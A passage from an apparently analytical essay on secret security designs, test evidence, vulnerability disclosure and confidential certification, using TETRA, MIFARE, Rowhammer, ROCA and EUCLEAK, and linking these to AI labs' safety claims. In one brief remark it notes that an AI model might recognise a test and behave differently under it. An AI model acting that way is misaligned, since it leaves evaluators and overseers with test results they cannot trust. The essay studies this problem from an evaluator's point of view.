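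Anyone can now download ETSI's *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications* (2025), and outside cryptographers soon began analysing the ciphers. One of their papers, *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3*, classes TEA1, TEA4 and TEA7 as obviously weakened. TEA7 is one of the three newer ciphers, so ETSI was still issuing a weakened cipher long after the 1990s.

The publication covered only the ciphers that protect the link between a radio and the network. Some users, including intelligence agencies and special forces, add end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on one radio and unscrambles it only on the recipient's. This layer's design was also secret, and Midnight Blue had to reverse-engineer it too. In August 2025 the firm disclosed six more vulnerabilities in TETRA, four of them critical, and iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted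 wireless comms* reports that some undermine the end-to-end encryption. In one radio the researchers examined, the end-to-end layer cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits, according to Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*. It is unclear who uses that version, but those who do have much less protection than the key length suggests.

### Old designs, bad implementations and deliberate weakness

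The MIFARE Classic failed mainly because its cipher was old. Its designers worked with the tiny chips of the early 1990s, which had little room for a stronger cipher, and Philips, later NXP, kept selling the card long after computers had become fast enough to break it. The Nijmegen researchers came to believe that by 2008 hardly anyone at NXP still knew how the card worked inside, and that its cryptographers had to look for the old manuals. If they were right, secrecy had kept the design from the company's own staff as well as from attackers. No outside researcher could have warned Philips in 2000 that the cipher was getting old, because the cipher was secret.

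The drives failed because their makers made mistakes in the software around the cipher. "AES-256" may have been an accurate description of the cipher itself, but it gave buyers false comfort. Even publishing the cipher's full specification would not have exposed the mistakes, so someone had to examine the finished drive to find them.

TEA1's designers, by contrast, knew about its weakness from the start. More internal testing would not have helped, because the cipher was working as they had designed it. Publishing the design would have exposed the weakness almost at once, because any cryptographer who read it could have seen that the key was shortened.

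NXP and the drive makers may have believed their own assurances, but whoever wrote TEA1 knew that its users were getting less than 80 bits of security. Because the designs were secret, a buyer could not tell an honest mistake from a concealed decision without taking the product apart.

Most of the people at risk had not bought the protection. Dutch commuters used whichever card the transport companies had chosen, and the companies had relied on NXP's word that the chip was secure. After the break, NXP's *Frequently Asked Questions* stated that only a system's owner and the firm that built the system can judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That is partly reasonable, since a canteen needs less security than a weapons store. But the owners had installed their systems without being allowed to see the cipher, and NXP expected that many systems had few countermeasures or none. It offered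 advice on countermeasures to interested parties under a confidentiality agreement.

In 2020 Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a Chinese maker of unlicensed MIFARE-compatible chips, released a card with defences against every known attack that needs only the card. Quarkslab (2024), a security company, defeated those defences and found a backdoor, a single key that works on every card of that model. Its researchers found Fudan's cards in hotels in the United States, Europe and India, and thought that many owners probably did not know who had made their chips, and so did not know whose security claims they were relying on.

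### What the case record leaves out

It is unsurprising that all these examples are failures, because researchers choose targets that look weak or important and publish when they break something. A team that spends two years on a sound product may have little to publish. Much of this evidence also comes from a few skilled people in the Netherlands. Carlo Meijer worked on all three cases (the hardened MIFARE cards, the drives and TETRA), and most of the other researchers also came from Nijmegen or worked with people who did.

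Published failures don't show how common faulty protections are. Suppose companies have sold 100 secret protections and researchers publish only when they break one. The public record would contain ten failures and no successes whether ten were faulty and researchers found them all, or 90 were faulty and researchers had time to break only ten. A longer list of failures doesn't solve this problem. Midnight Blue names secret ciphers in mobile, satellite and cordless telephones that outsiders also broke, but nobody seems to keep a list of the secret ciphers that survived.

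Some secret protections have survived so far. TEA3 was secret for decades, and *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* reports a structure so odd that it at first looked like a deliberate weakness, but the researchers could not turn it into a practical attack. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists Seagate's drives as unaffected by the 2018 findings. This is weaker evidence, because the listing relies on Seagate's own statement that its drives have certified mitigations.

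Such successes are hard to count because, as Verdult (2015) explains in *The (in)security of proprietary cryptography*, outsiders can hardly assess a cipher while it stays secret, and its strength depends entirely on the competence of the company that designed it. A secret protection that nobody has broken may be strong, or nobody may have tried to break it. TEA3 could be counted as a survivor only because outsiders had seen its design, which Midnight Blue reverse-engineered and ETSI later published.

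Openly specified designs fail too. Wi-Fi networks have long relied on WPA2, a security protocol that follows a published standard. Researchers had proved mathematically that its handshake, the exchange that sets up encryption when a device joins a network, was secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven announced KRACK, an attack on that handshake that can let someone within radio range decrypt and forge traffic. The proof was correct but did not cover the behaviour that the attack exploited. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), called the vulnerability "pretty straightforward" and asked why it had lasted so many years. The first official repair was incomplete, and the same two researchers got round it in 2018.

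WPA2 had been in use for more than a decade by then, about as long as the MIFARE Classic had been when Nohl and colleagues examined it. That delay is a problem for the argument that publishing a design brings its flaws to light quickly. Publication lets outsiders check a design, but somebody still has to do the work and look in the right place.

The studies described here show that a maker's claim can be wrong for a long time while large and careful organisations rely on it. The first public findings came 13 years after launch for the MIFARE Classic and 28 years after launch for TETRA. The studies don't show how often this happens, so they don't provide a failure rate for secret protections, let alone for the safety claims of AI labs. To find out whether secret protections fail more often than open ones, researchers would have to pick products of both kinds at random, spend the same effort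 on each and publish every result, which none of these studies did.

However, the case against secrecy doesn't depend on how often secret protections fail. In 2010 TEA1 and TEA3 were both secret ciphers from the same standards body, with 80-bit keys. TEA3 has so far resisted attack, but TEA1 gave its users only 32 bits of security. The rules on who could have TEA3 suggested that it was the stronger of the two, but a water company using TEA1 could not have learned from any public document how much weaker its radios were.

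## What a passed test proves when the design is secret

A buyer who can't see how a protection works has to judge it by its test results. Frigo and colleagues studied 42 memory modules on sale around 2020. All of them withstood the standard attacks, but 13 failed the adaptive tests.

### Forty-two passes

Suppose a tester picks 42 modules at random from a market in which a share p of modules would fail the standard attacks. The chance that all 42 pass is (1 − p)^42. If p were 10 per cent, that chance would be only about 1.2 per cent, so after 42 passes the tester could reasonably rule out a failure rate that high. Statisticians conventionally use a cutoff of 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^42 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/42), so the tester could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 6.9 per cent of modules would fail.

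Under the adaptive tests, 13 modules failed, or 31 per cent. A failure rate of 6.9 per cent would have produced only about three failures. The 6.9 per cent limit was calculated correctly, but it applies only to failures under the attacks that the tester ran. After 4,200 passes the limit would have fallen to 0.07 per cent, but the modules would have been just as vulnerable to other attacks.

The calculation also assumes that the modules were chosen at random, which these 42 were not, and that the product behaves the same way under test as in use. The second assumption is safe for a memory chip but not for an AI model that can recognise a test.

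Secrecy makes this problem worse because testers who don't know the design have a harder time choosing attacks that might work. Frigo and colleagues found failures only after working out how some of the mitigations behaved. Most testers don't have time for that, so they replay known attacks, which a competent maker will already have designed against.

No amount of testing removes the difficulty completely. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but none can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Tests can therefore refute a claim of immunity. But nobody can refute a claim that some condition is enough to make a system insecure, because that would take a system that meets the condition and is known to be secure. A maker who says that publishing a design would make the product insecure is making this second kind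 of claim.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends treating security claims as the philosopher Karl Popper treated scientific theories, which improve as people find counterexamples. On that view, a pass is stronger evidence the harder testers tried to make the product fail.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

We can quantify this with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The figures below are invented to show the reasoning.

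If 60 of 100 secret protections are sound and 40 are flawed, a buyer who picks one at random should be 60 per cent confident that it is sound. If sound protections pass every test and flawed ones pass the maker's own test 80 per cent of the time, 60 sound and 32 flawed protections will pass that test. A pass therefore raises the buyer's confidence to 60/92, or about 65 per cent. If flawed protections pass an adaptive test 20 per cent of the time, eight of them will get through, and a pass on that test raises confidence to 60/68, or about 88 per cent.

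The two tests differ only in how often a flawed protection passes. A buyer therefore needs at least a rough idea of that rate, and can hardly estimate it without knowing what the testers tried and how the protection works.

The Rowhammer results provide real figures for this calculation. All 13 modules that later failed had passed the standard attacks, so the pass rate among modules known to be flawed was 100 per cent. Such a pass should have left the buyer's confidence unchanged at 60 per cent. The adaptive test may also have been weaker than the invented one. If the other 29 modules were also flawed, which the 2021 studies suggest but don't prove, then 29 of the 42 flawed modules, or 69 per cent, passed it, and a pass would raise confidence only to about 68 per cent.

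### Publishing only the passes

So far the buyer has seen the result of every test. Suppose instead that a maker has three teams run the same test independently, publishes one pass and withholds the other two results. With three attempts, a flawed protection passes the maker's test at least once with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent, and the adaptive test with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 per cent.

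| Test | Flawed protections that pass one try | Confidence after a single pass | Confidence when the maker publishes one pass out of three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's own test | 80% | 65% | 60% |
| Adaptive test | 20% | 88% | 75% |

The maker's published pass is now almost worthless as evidence, and the adaptive one has lost nearly half its value. With ten tries instead of three, a published adaptive pass would raise the buyer's confidence only to 63 per cent. If the maker had published all three adaptive results and all were passes, the buyer could be 99.5 per cent confident. A single failure would have shown that the design was flawed.

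These figures assume that the three teams miss flaws independently. Teams that work from the same list of attacks tend to miss the same flaws, so extra tries would add less to a flawed product's chance of passing, and three published passes would be weaker evidence that a product is sound.

Withholding failures does less damage when each product gets one test that the maker fixed in advance. A published pass is then as strong evidence for that product as it would be if failures were published too, but products with no published result are harder to judge. Suppose half of all makers run the adaptive test once and publish only passes. Of the 100 protections, 66 have no published result: 30 sound and 20 flawed ones that nobody tested, and 16 that failed. A buyer who knew this should be only 45 per cent confident that a product with no published result is sound. But buyers seldom know how many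 makers ran a test, so they can't tell how much to distrust such a product.

### Openness in an ideal world

Hiding a design makes its flaws harder for both attackers and testers to find, and the two effects might cancel out. In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that they do under ideal conditions.

The argument comes from the study of software reliability. Testing finds the most obvious bugs first. Ten minutes of testing might find a bug that causes a failure about every ten minutes, and after a million hours of testing and repair, few bugs should be left that cause failures more often than once in a million hours. If bug i causes failures at a rate Eᵢ, the chance that it is still hidden after t random tests is e^(−Eᵢt). Anderson added up the bugs that remain in a large system and found that the chance of a failure on the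 next test is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code.

Suppose secrecy makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders could see the design when they tested, an attacker who can't see it succeeds only K/(λt) of the time, so secrecy clearly helps. But if the defenders couldn't see it either, their t hours of testing found only as much as t/λ hours would have with the design. Replacing t with t/λ in K/(λt) cancels the λs, so the attacker's chance is K/t again. If λ is 5, a bug that once took ten minutes to find takes the attacker 50 minutes, but the defenders have left more such bugs in the product.

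One objection is that secrecy doesn't hinder the defenders, because the maker's own staff can see the design. Anderson replied that in commercial software, a few dozen insiders test a product for perhaps a year, and then tens of thousands of outsiders try it without the source code. Even if lacking the source made testing 100 times harder (λ = 100), the outsiders' work would soon far exceed the insiders'. That is plausible for an operating system, but less so for a Rowhammer mitigation, which only a handful of laboratories study seriously.

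Anderson set out the conditions for the argument in a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. There must be enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs must be independent and of a similar kind, people must find them at random, and makers must fix them as soon as anyone finds them. Hardly any of these conditions held in the cases in the earlier sections. TEA1 had one decisive weakness, which was deliberate. Researchers searched for memory flaws rather than finding them at random, and the makers could not repair the modules they had sold.

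Anderson meant his theorem to direct attention to whatever breaks the symmetry between open and closed systems, and he did not claim that they are equally secure in practice. Several of his examples bear on secret protections.

A test's result depends partly on the testers' attitude. Anderson observed that evaluators paid by the maker are often far worse at finding flaws than the rivals, students and criminals who go after a product once it is on sale. Flaws can also be related, so finding one can lead to others. Banks had relied for some 20 years on special processors to protect the PINs of cash cards, but the lack of published attacks was very weak evidence of security, because few people outside the payment industry had paid the processors any attention. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

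Makers' incentives also matter. Anderson's group had long dealt with companies that kept quiet about bugs and fixed them only when publicity forced them to, perhaps because a fix undermined earlier promises of absolute protection. One company was warned nine months before publication and spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

Other asymmetries favour attackers whether or not the design is open. If a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find, an attacker who needs only one can expect to find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, which leaves about one chance in a thousand that the attacker's bug is among them. Publishing the design of such a system would bring in more defenders but would not make it safe.

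Some deviations favour secrecy. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, checking an open program for the weakness may be easy, while checking a closed one may take much more work, so users of the closed program may get more time. Attackers can also concentrate on one neglected part of a system, while volunteers tend to fix only what annoys them. Anderson doubted that volunteers would examine an obscure component as closely as an enemy government would.

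### Swire's model

Anderson's theorem identifies conditions under which openness makes no difference. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to identify when it does. Cryptographers insist that there is no security in obscurity, while soldiers learn that disclosure helps the enemy, and Swire thought each group might be right about its own problems. His model compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

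| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the information is already widely available | Open source: many users can find and repair flaws |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the enemy learns the plan, and the defenders already know it | Information sharing: defenders need the details, but so do attackers |

Whether secrecy works depends largely on how often an attacker can try. A hidden trap may well stop the first soldier who walks into it, but is much less useful against someone who can come back every night and learn a little more. Swire argued that firewalls, mass-market software and encryption mostly face the second kind of attacker, who can easily probe them again and again.

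Memory modules fit this description very well, since their owners can probe them in private. Disclosure would also help customers who want to build their own protections. Swire's model therefore supports disclosure for the next generation of memory, but less clearly for modules already in use, which their owners can't repair.

A service that runs on the maker's own computers is a harder case. In an exchange quoted in Dave Aitel's security mailing list post *Security & Obscurity* (2004), Swire noted that an attacker can't always keep trying, for instance when the software runs on someone else's system. An AI lab can cut off people who probe its model, so secrecy may protect a lab's safeguards better than it protected memory chips.

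*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) pointed out that the model ranks these effects only as high or low. Its variable L represents how much attackers learn from each attempt, and Swire agreed in a reply on the same blog that L is often hard to estimate. Two people can therefore accept the model and still disagree about a particular product, and a maker who wants to keep a design secret can always rate the danger of disclosure as high.

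*Security by Obscurity*, a response from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), objects that cryptographers care about which secrets a system depends on and never opposed secrecy in general. The owner of a randomly chosen key can calculate how long an attacker would need to guess it, but nobody can do the same for working out a hidden design. A buyer of a TEA3 radio can at least say how long an 80-bit key should take to guess, while no such figure exists for uncovering the secret design of Target Row Refresh.

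### A market for lemons

If buyers can't tell a sound protection from a flawed one, makers have little reason to pay for a sound one. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car.

In an invented example, a buyer would pay $60 for a memory module with a sound mitigation and $40 for one with a flawed mitigation. The sound module costs $55 to make and the flawed one $38. If buyers could tell them apart, both makers could sell at a profit. When the labels are identical and half the modules are sound, a sensible buyer will offer no more than the average, $50. The maker of the sound module now loses $5 on each sale and either leaves the market or starts making flawed modules too. Once buyers realise that only flawed modules are left, the price falls to $40, and those who would have paid $60 for a sound module can't buy one.

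Anderson and Moore apply this kind of reasoning to security in *Information Security Economics*. According to TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers get no reward for strengthening their code. Anderson and Moore also observe that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them don't bear the full cost of a failure.

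The memory market had the same basic problem, since nearly all the modules carried the same "unlimited" code. A company that had spent more on a better mitigation could not have used the code to show it. The comparison is imperfect because the seller in the textbook version knows which cars are bad, while the memory makers may have believed in their own mitigations. Sellers of good products can also often overcome the problem by offering a guarantee or letting buyers inspect the goods. Memory makers could have invited inspection, but each would have had to reveal its design to competitors.

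Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), argued that a company's incentive to disclose depends on two largely independent judgements, one about security and one about competitive advantage. A company may therefore keep a design secret for commercial reasons even when publishing it would make customers safer, and outsiders cannot tell which motive is behind the secrecy.

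### What secrecy can achieve

The best defence of secrecy is *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, written by someone who helped to popularise the slogan against it. *Security Through Obscurity* argues that people misuse the phrase. A hidden design makes an attack more laborious, and it may help defenders notice the attack, because an attacker has to probe the system to learn about it and the probing can give warning.

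The post adds that most software contains undiscovered flaws, and that users are safer while those flaws stay undiscovered. In many cases, the public is in little danger until someone publishes both a flaw and a way to exploit it.

The hardware cases support some of this. The MIFARE Classic's cipher stayed secret for 13 years, and transport companies sold many journeys in that time. A maker can use such a period to develop a replacement and earn back what it spent on the design. Secrecy also saves the maker work. Anderson noted that if outside testers could read a program's source code, they would find more bugs early and the maker's staff would have to fix them all, which might be a rational argument for keeping the code closed.

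But the benefit is temporary, and it depends on what the maker does with the time. NXP went on selling the same cipher. The maker also can't be sure when the time has run out. The CERIAS post points out that an attacker who discovers a secret and tells nobody can keep using it until someone else notices. It concludes that makers should not depend on secrecy as their primary protection and should build several layers, so that a product can survive the discovery of a flaw.

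Secrecy makes an attacker work harder and helps the maker recover its investment. Those are good reasons to keep a design from the public, but they don't help a buyer judge the product or make a passed test more informative.

### How fast makers repair flaws

The case for secrecy also relies on makers fixing flaws they hear about privately. Researchers have measured how quickly software companies fix such flaws and whether publicity speeds them up.

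Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, two large sources of vulnerability reports. At any given moment, an unpatched flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to be patched if it was public. Companies also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated that instant disclosure brought patches almost 29 days sooner.

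A second public data set gave consistent results. Still, the researchers did not assign disclosures at random, so flaws that became public may have differed in other ways from those that stayed private. The data are also about two decades old.

More recent figures come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. It normally gives a company 90 days to release a repair, with 14 more if one is nearly ready, and then publishes the details. Schoen (2022) counted 376 flaws that the team reported under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. Companies had fixed 351 of them, or 93 per cent. Repairs took an average of 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 and 52 days for those reported in 2021. Only one flaw reported in 2021 missed both the deadline and the extension.

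Over the three years, the average time to fix a flaw ranged from 25 days for Linux to 83 for Microsoft and 109 for Oracle, though Oracle had only seven flaws in the count. Much of the delay can come after the fix is written. For WebKit, the browser engine that Apple uses, a public fix took about 12 days, and attackers could study it for another 61 days before users received it.

Schoen warned that the samples were small and that the researchers' choice of targets could have shifted the averages. Companies may also act faster for Project Zero than for others, because they trust its reports and know that it will publish. The averages leave out the 14 flaws that companies declined to fix and the 11 that were still open. The figures show that companies can usually meet a deadline, but without a comparison group that had no deadline, they can't show how much the deadline sped up repairs.

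Publication can also help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 exploited flaws and found that releasing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies hurry, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*.

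That last finding seems to contradict Arora and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Arora and colleagues looked at the publication of information about a flaw, while the Kenna study looked at working attack code and only at flaws that somebody had exploited. Together they suggest telling the public that a flaw exists while withholding the means to exploit it. Project Zero began testing a similar policy in July 2025. According to Willis (2025), within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now announces which company received the report, which product the flaw affects and when the 90 days run out. It withholds the technical details until the deadline or, if the company repairs the flaw in time, for up to 30 days after the repair so that users can install it.

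These studies mainly concern software, which a company can repair after the sale. The memory makers had more warning of TRRespass than Project Zero allows, but they could not have repaired modules already in use under any deadline. Publication helped the owners of those modules by letting them take precautions and ask harder questions before buying more.

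## What confidential certification missed

A maker can keep its design secret from competitors and still let outsiders examine it if experts test the product in private and the public sees only their verdict. Government agencies can't take apart every router they buy, so they depend heavily on this compromise.

The best-known form of confidential certification is Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates. Drawing on experience as an evaluator at an American laboratory, Patel (2026) reports in *SoK* that an evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Makers pay because governments sometimes cannot buy a product without a certificate.

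### How a product gets its certificate

The maker first writes a Security Target. This document identifies the product, specifies the parts the laboratory will examine, and lists the security claims. For many types of product, the maker must start from a Protection Profile, a published set of requirements with prescribed tests.

The maker also chooses the laboratory and pays it. The laboratories are private companies, as *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains, but they need official accreditation. They see material that the public doesn't, which for security chips includes the source code.

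The evaluators set up the product by following the maker's instructions, run the tests and then look for further weaknesses. In evaluations against a Protection Profile, they search public sources for known flaws and try any that might apply. They assume an attacker has little time, standard equipment and only public knowledge. Chips for bank cards and passports get a much harder examination. Common Criteria grades the search for weaknesses from 1 to 5, and at level 5 the evaluators assume a highly capable attacker.

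The laboratory records its work in an Evaluation Technical Report and sends it to a national certifying body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which reviews the work and issues the certificate. The certifying body publishes the Security Target and a summary called the Certification Report, but the Evaluation Technical Report stays confidential. The public can therefore read what the maker claimed and that the laboratory agreed, but not the full record of what the evaluators tried. A buyer would need that record to judge how much to trust a pass.

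### ROCA

Infineon is one of the largest makers of security chips, small processors that store secret keys and use them to sign or decrypt data. In October 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw, called ROCA, in the software library that generated RSA keys on these chips. RSA is a widely used system in which each owner has a public key and a matching private one. Nobody should be able to work out the private key from the public one, but Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that this was practical for keys from this library. Anyone who did so could sign documents in the owner's name without touching the chip.

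Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. Some of the chips dated from 2012, according to the researchers' announcement, CRoCS's *Public disclosure*. SC Magazine's *ROCA vulnerability threatens RSA encrypted devices on heels of KRACK scare* (2017) reported that affected devices had passed Common Criteria, at one of its higher overall levels, and FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic products.

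The attack would take one processor core up to 100 years for a key of the common 2,048-bit length, and half that on average. But an attacker could divide the work, so 1,000 cores would need at most about five weeks. In slides for an Estonian audience, Ansper (2017) estimated somewhat more, about 140 core-years per key. One heading in the slides was "Certified is not Secure".

Estonians use their identity cards to vote online, but their government learned of the flaw only in early September 2017, shortly before municipal elections. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, describe how an earlier warning had failed. On 20 June, an affected Austrian health provider sent a memo to all EU member states. The memo listed two vulnerable products and named the company that built them around Infineon's chips, but did not mention Infineon.

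An official who looked up those two products in the public certificates could have traced them to two Infineon chips, and from there to more than a hundred other certified products. Estonia's card was not among them. It used a different certified chip with the same faulty library.

The authorities blocked the affected cards on 3 November and issued new digital credentials for them. Officials had found no evidence of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). But the episode shows how a certificate can spread a mistake, because makers build certified parts into other certified products, and each product relies on the evaluation of its parts. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) identified just a dozen components that at least 10 per cent of all certified products relied on.

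### EUCLEAK

Seven years later, Infineon's library turned out to have another serious flaw. When the chips used a secret key to create a common type of digital signature, they leaked enough information for someone close by to recover the key. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) demonstrated the leak on a YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they log in. With a few minutes' access to an opened device, an attacker could copy the secret key for one of the owner's accounts.

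Roche works for NinjaLab, a French company that tests the security of such chips. The paper states that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. Its data mostly support this. The certificates it lists date from 2010 to 2024. The certifications total 77 in the summary chart and 83 in the appendix, and there were also 27 smaller reviews of changes to already certified products.

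About a third of the certifications in the appendix were for trusted platform modules, security chips found in ordinary computers, which the laboratories evaluated at level 4 out of 5, so "highest level" is a slight exaggeration. The certifications also did not amount to 80 independent searches for flaws, because many were repeat evaluations of the same chip and BSI issued all but two of the certifications.

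The number of products with the flaw is also uncertain. NinjaLab carried out the full attack on two products and found strong signs of the same weakness in two more. Roche suspected that every Infineon security chip running the company's library was vulnerable. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this, but it wrote a fix. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some BSI-certified products later needed new certificates because they met the criteria only with updated software.

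Because the Evaluation Technical Reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell why the laboratories missed either flaw. The evaluators may have examined the faulty code and seen nothing wrong, or they may never have looked at it closely. A certifying body would need to respond differently in each case, and buyers can't check whether it did.

### What certification does catch

The laboratories do find faults. Patel describes typical ones, such as a product that offers nine encryption options when its maker claims twelve, or one that accepts an outdated protocol it is supposed to reject. The maker then has to fix the product or withdraw the claim before it gets a certificate. A buyer with no laboratory would probably never notice these faults.

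Many of these successes stay hidden because certification is confidential. If a laboratory finds a flaw and the maker repairs it before the product goes on sale, the public may never hear about it. The public record of certification, like that of secret protections, therefore consists mostly of failures.

EUCLEAK was also very hard to find and use. NinjaLab's work took two years, with long breaks. An attacker would need physical access to the device, technical skill, about €10,000 of equipment and usually the owner's password. The attacker would also have to repair the device's casing so the owner didn't notice, and repeat the measurements for every account. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because logging in without one would leave them more exposed to ordinary password theft.

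NinjaLab had found what the certification laboratories missed. When Infineon had a repair ready, it offered NinjaLab a chip to test. NinjaLab declined because it could hardly verify the change without the source code, and it left the job to the certification laboratory, which would have the code.

Janovsky and colleagues matched 5,356 Common Criteria certificates against a public database of vulnerabilities and found known flaws in 362 of the products. Products with higher assurance levels had less severe flaws on average, with a correlation of −0.28 (zero would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one), but the number of flaws hardly varied with the level. Certification may have prevented the worst mistakes, or products that aim for a high level may have been simpler or better made to begin with. The analysis left out smart cards, the category that includes many of the chips affected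 by ROCA and EUCLEAK, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database.

Other findings in the same study are less favourable. About 41 per cent of the flaws were already public before certification. Some of these may have been in parts of the product outside the evaluation, but one maker took three years after certification to repair three flaws that were already public when its product was certified. The other 59 per cent became public only after certification, so the laboratory could not have looked them up.

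### Does it matter who pays?

A laboratory that wants more work from a maker has a reason to be lenient with it. Patel thinks this matters most in the search for unknown flaws, because no rule can prescribe how hard an evaluator should look. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on security laboratories. The best evidence on auditors in general comes from a randomised experiment on factory pollution, run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, which *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes.

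Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. On paper, auditors had to renew their accreditation every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their accreditation for false reports.

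Even so, everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical plant in the study cost about $800. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

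- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 that covered the cost of the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers', from about $700 for the least accurate to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

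Towards the end, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported nearly 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 56 per cent were, so auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent as compliant. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did.

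The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to about 5. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant was not paying it. The drop was therefore not simply the result of better auditors joining the scheme.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator using its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations. A few very dirty plants under the old arrangement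 also account for part of the average fall, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. They also warn that the benefits might fade after two years if, for example, the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

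### From smokestacks to security chips

The Gujarat results show that the way auditors are hired and paid can change what they report. Duflo and colleagues cite some support from finance, in a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

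It is much less clear that independent payment would have exposed ROCA or EUCLEAK. The Gujarat auditors were apparently inventing numbers they could have measured with standard equipment. Roche makes no such accusation against the laboratories that evaluated Infineon's chips, and describes such laboratories as highly skilled. An honest laboratory with no financial tie to Infineon might have missed both flaws too.

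Checking an auditor's work is also harder in security. An engineer can return to a factory ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but a flaw in a chip, or in an AI lab's safeguards, may stay unknown for years. A second laboratory could repeat a sample of the tests, which would expose skipped work but not a weakness that both laboratories overlooked. A certifying body could also plant flaws in some products and see which laboratories found them. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever commissions the inspection secretly changes what there is to find.

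Even if someone else paid the laboratory, the maker would still control the Security Target, which sets the boundary of the evaluation. An honest laboratory would still examine only what was inside that boundary.

Gujarat's reforms seem most likely to help with the parts of an evaluation that a second laboratory can repeat, such as the prescribed tests. It is unclear whether they would also help with the search for unknown flaws. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly, so there was little to compare that arrangement with.

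### How to read a certificate

A certificate covers one version of a product, in one configuration, evaluated against the claims in its Security Target. A buyer needs to find out five things before relying on it.

| What to find out | Where to look | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Security Target | The maker leaves out the features that customers use most |
| Version and settings | Certificate and the maker's special setup instructions | The buyer installs an update or changes a setting, and the certificate no longer applies |
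| Tests run | Protection Profile, if there is one, and Certification Report | The laboratory tested some functions much more thoroughly than others, but all of them passed |
| Payer | Usually the maker | The laboratory hopes for more work from the company it is judging |
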